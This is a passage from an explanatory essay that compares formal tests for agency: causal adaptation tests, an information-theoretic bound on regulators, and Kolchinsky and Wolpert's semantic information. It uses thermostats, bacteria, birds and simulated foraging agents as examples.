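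If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would keep switching it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The training process is an agent, but the program it produces generally isn't, because the program doesn't change how it acts after training. A program could therefore beat every human at chess without counting as an agent.

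Including the process that created a system solves this problem, but then many more things pass the test. For example, a knee-jerk reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so the reflex and its evolution together would pass.

The objection about finished programs is weaker when a program's fixed rule includes a way to learn. Consider a toy mouse with the permanent rule "try each side twenty times, then keep choosing the side that worked better". It would usually adapt to all four worlds in the table without any change to its rule. MacDermott and colleagues note that people can teach a language model some things in its prompt, and they treat adaptation as varying in degree and speed. Whether a finished program passes therefore depends on what it can observe and how long the experimenter waits.

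In a comment on the forum summary of *Discovering Agents*, a reader argues that there is no clear line between ordinary variables and mechanisms, since people can change their policy in response to a single event. This flexibility makes it harder to separate a system's rule from its individual actions, so the experimenter has to decide what counts as the policy before the test can give an answer.

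### The information a regulator needs

Control information is more useful for ruling regulation out. LuValle and colleagues prove that, for one kind of task, a regulator can't succeed without it. Suppose each day's weather is warm or cold with equal chance, and a controller has to turn a heater down or up to match. The information passes from the weather to a sensor, from the sensor to the controller's action, and from the action to the heater's response. If the response is wrong with probability ε, and ε is less than one half, each of these three links must carry at least

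1 − h(ε) bits

where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The reason is that a response that is usually right carries information about the weather, and a chain can't carry more information than its weakest link.

The working controller succeeded 78.8% of the time, so each link needed at least 0.25 bits, and even its weakest links carried about twice that. The reversed controller carried the same amounts but usually failed, so no formula that uses only these amounts can distinguish the two. An investigator also has to specify what counts as success.

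The comparison also counts against the idea that agents influence their surroundings more than their surroundings influence them. In the working controller, the sensor and heater links carried the same amount of information, so the difference between outward and inward influence was zero.

The theorem applies only if the challenge is unpredictable, requires different responses, and can't affect the outcome by another route. If the weather alternated every day, a controller could follow a timetable. If warm weather also opened a window directly, the room might stay comfortable without the controller. A dormant seed whose coat protects it in any weather doesn't need to respond at all. LuValle and colleagues therefore warn that finding no influence in a test doesn't rule out agency, because the result applies only to the changes and the horizon tested.

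### Information that keeps a system going

The standard of success could be the system's own survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to continue existing. They measure it by comparing the system's normal future with its future after the correlations between the system and its environment are scrambled.

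They give three examples:

- If someone swapped rocks between fields, the rocks would be no more likely to turn to dust within a year.
- If someone moved hurricanes to other places with warm oceans and cool air, they would be in much the same state an hour later.
- If someone moved birds that had hidden food to other parts of a forest, the birds couldn't find their food and more of them would die within a year.

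So the information matters for the birds, but hardly at all for the rocks or hurricanes.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how well a system persists by the entropy of its later state. They use low entropy because a living thing can survive in only a tiny fraction of the arrangements its atoms could take. The value of the information is

H(later state after scrambling) − H(later state normally)

One example is a simulated agent in the middle of a row of five locations, one of which contained food. The agent had complete information about the food's location, which is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Scrambling all of this information raised the entropy of the agent's later state by 22.1 bits, because an agent that went too long without food entered a "death" state with very high entropy.

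The agent doesn't need all 2.32 bits, though. It can eat from one location away, so if the food is in any of the three middle locations, it can eat immediately. It only has to distinguish between the left end, the middle three and the right end, which have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. That takes 1.37 bits, which is its semantic information. The other 0.95 bits make no difference to its survival.

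The value can be negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it, so scrambling its information would help it survive. Its amount of semantic information is still positive, because this includes all bits that affect survival, whether they help or harm it. As with the reversed controller, the number of bits alone doesn't show whether the system uses them well.

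They suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information, but leave open whether to measure this by amount, value or something else. The scientist also has to choose the boundary, the timescale, the starting conditions and the definition of persistence. Low entropy is an imperfect definition of persistence because it doesn't show whether a system has kept its identity. As they note, a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

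Where we draw the system's boundary can reverse the result. Scrambling a thermostat's information about the weather doesn't damage the thermostat, so the information has no value for its survival. But if the system includes the room, and persistence means keeping the temperature steady, scrambling raises the entropy of the temperature from 0 to 1.5 bits. A honeybee that detects an intruder, stings it and dies has used information in a way that harms its own survival but may help the hive's.

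### Where the tests disagree

Testing for adaptation and testing for survival can give different answers about whether something is an agent. Suppose a bacterium always swims towards a certain chemical because it usually leads to food. If the chemical started to lead to poison instead, the bacterium would keep following it. It would therefore fail Kenton and colleagues' test unless the test included its evolution, but it has semantic information in its usual surroundings. A program that learns where to find simulated cheese would pass the test because it adapts, but it lacks semantic information because the computer keeps running it whether or not it gets the cheese.

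| Test | What it needs besides control information | A difficult case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary in recorded data | A record of all the important common causes | Identical solar panels |
| Adaptation | Lasting changes to what actions lead to, and time to learn about them | A trained program with a fixed rule |
| Regulation | A standard of success | A seed that survives any weather |
| Survival | A definition of what it means for the system to persist | A bee that dies defending its hive |

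Of these, only the adaptation test handles both the falling rock and the idle gardener well. The rock would fall the same way whatever it was going to hit, while Mr Jones would turn on his sprinkler if the grass started to need more water. However, to use this test, an experimenter has to change how the world responds to the system and give the system a chance to find out.
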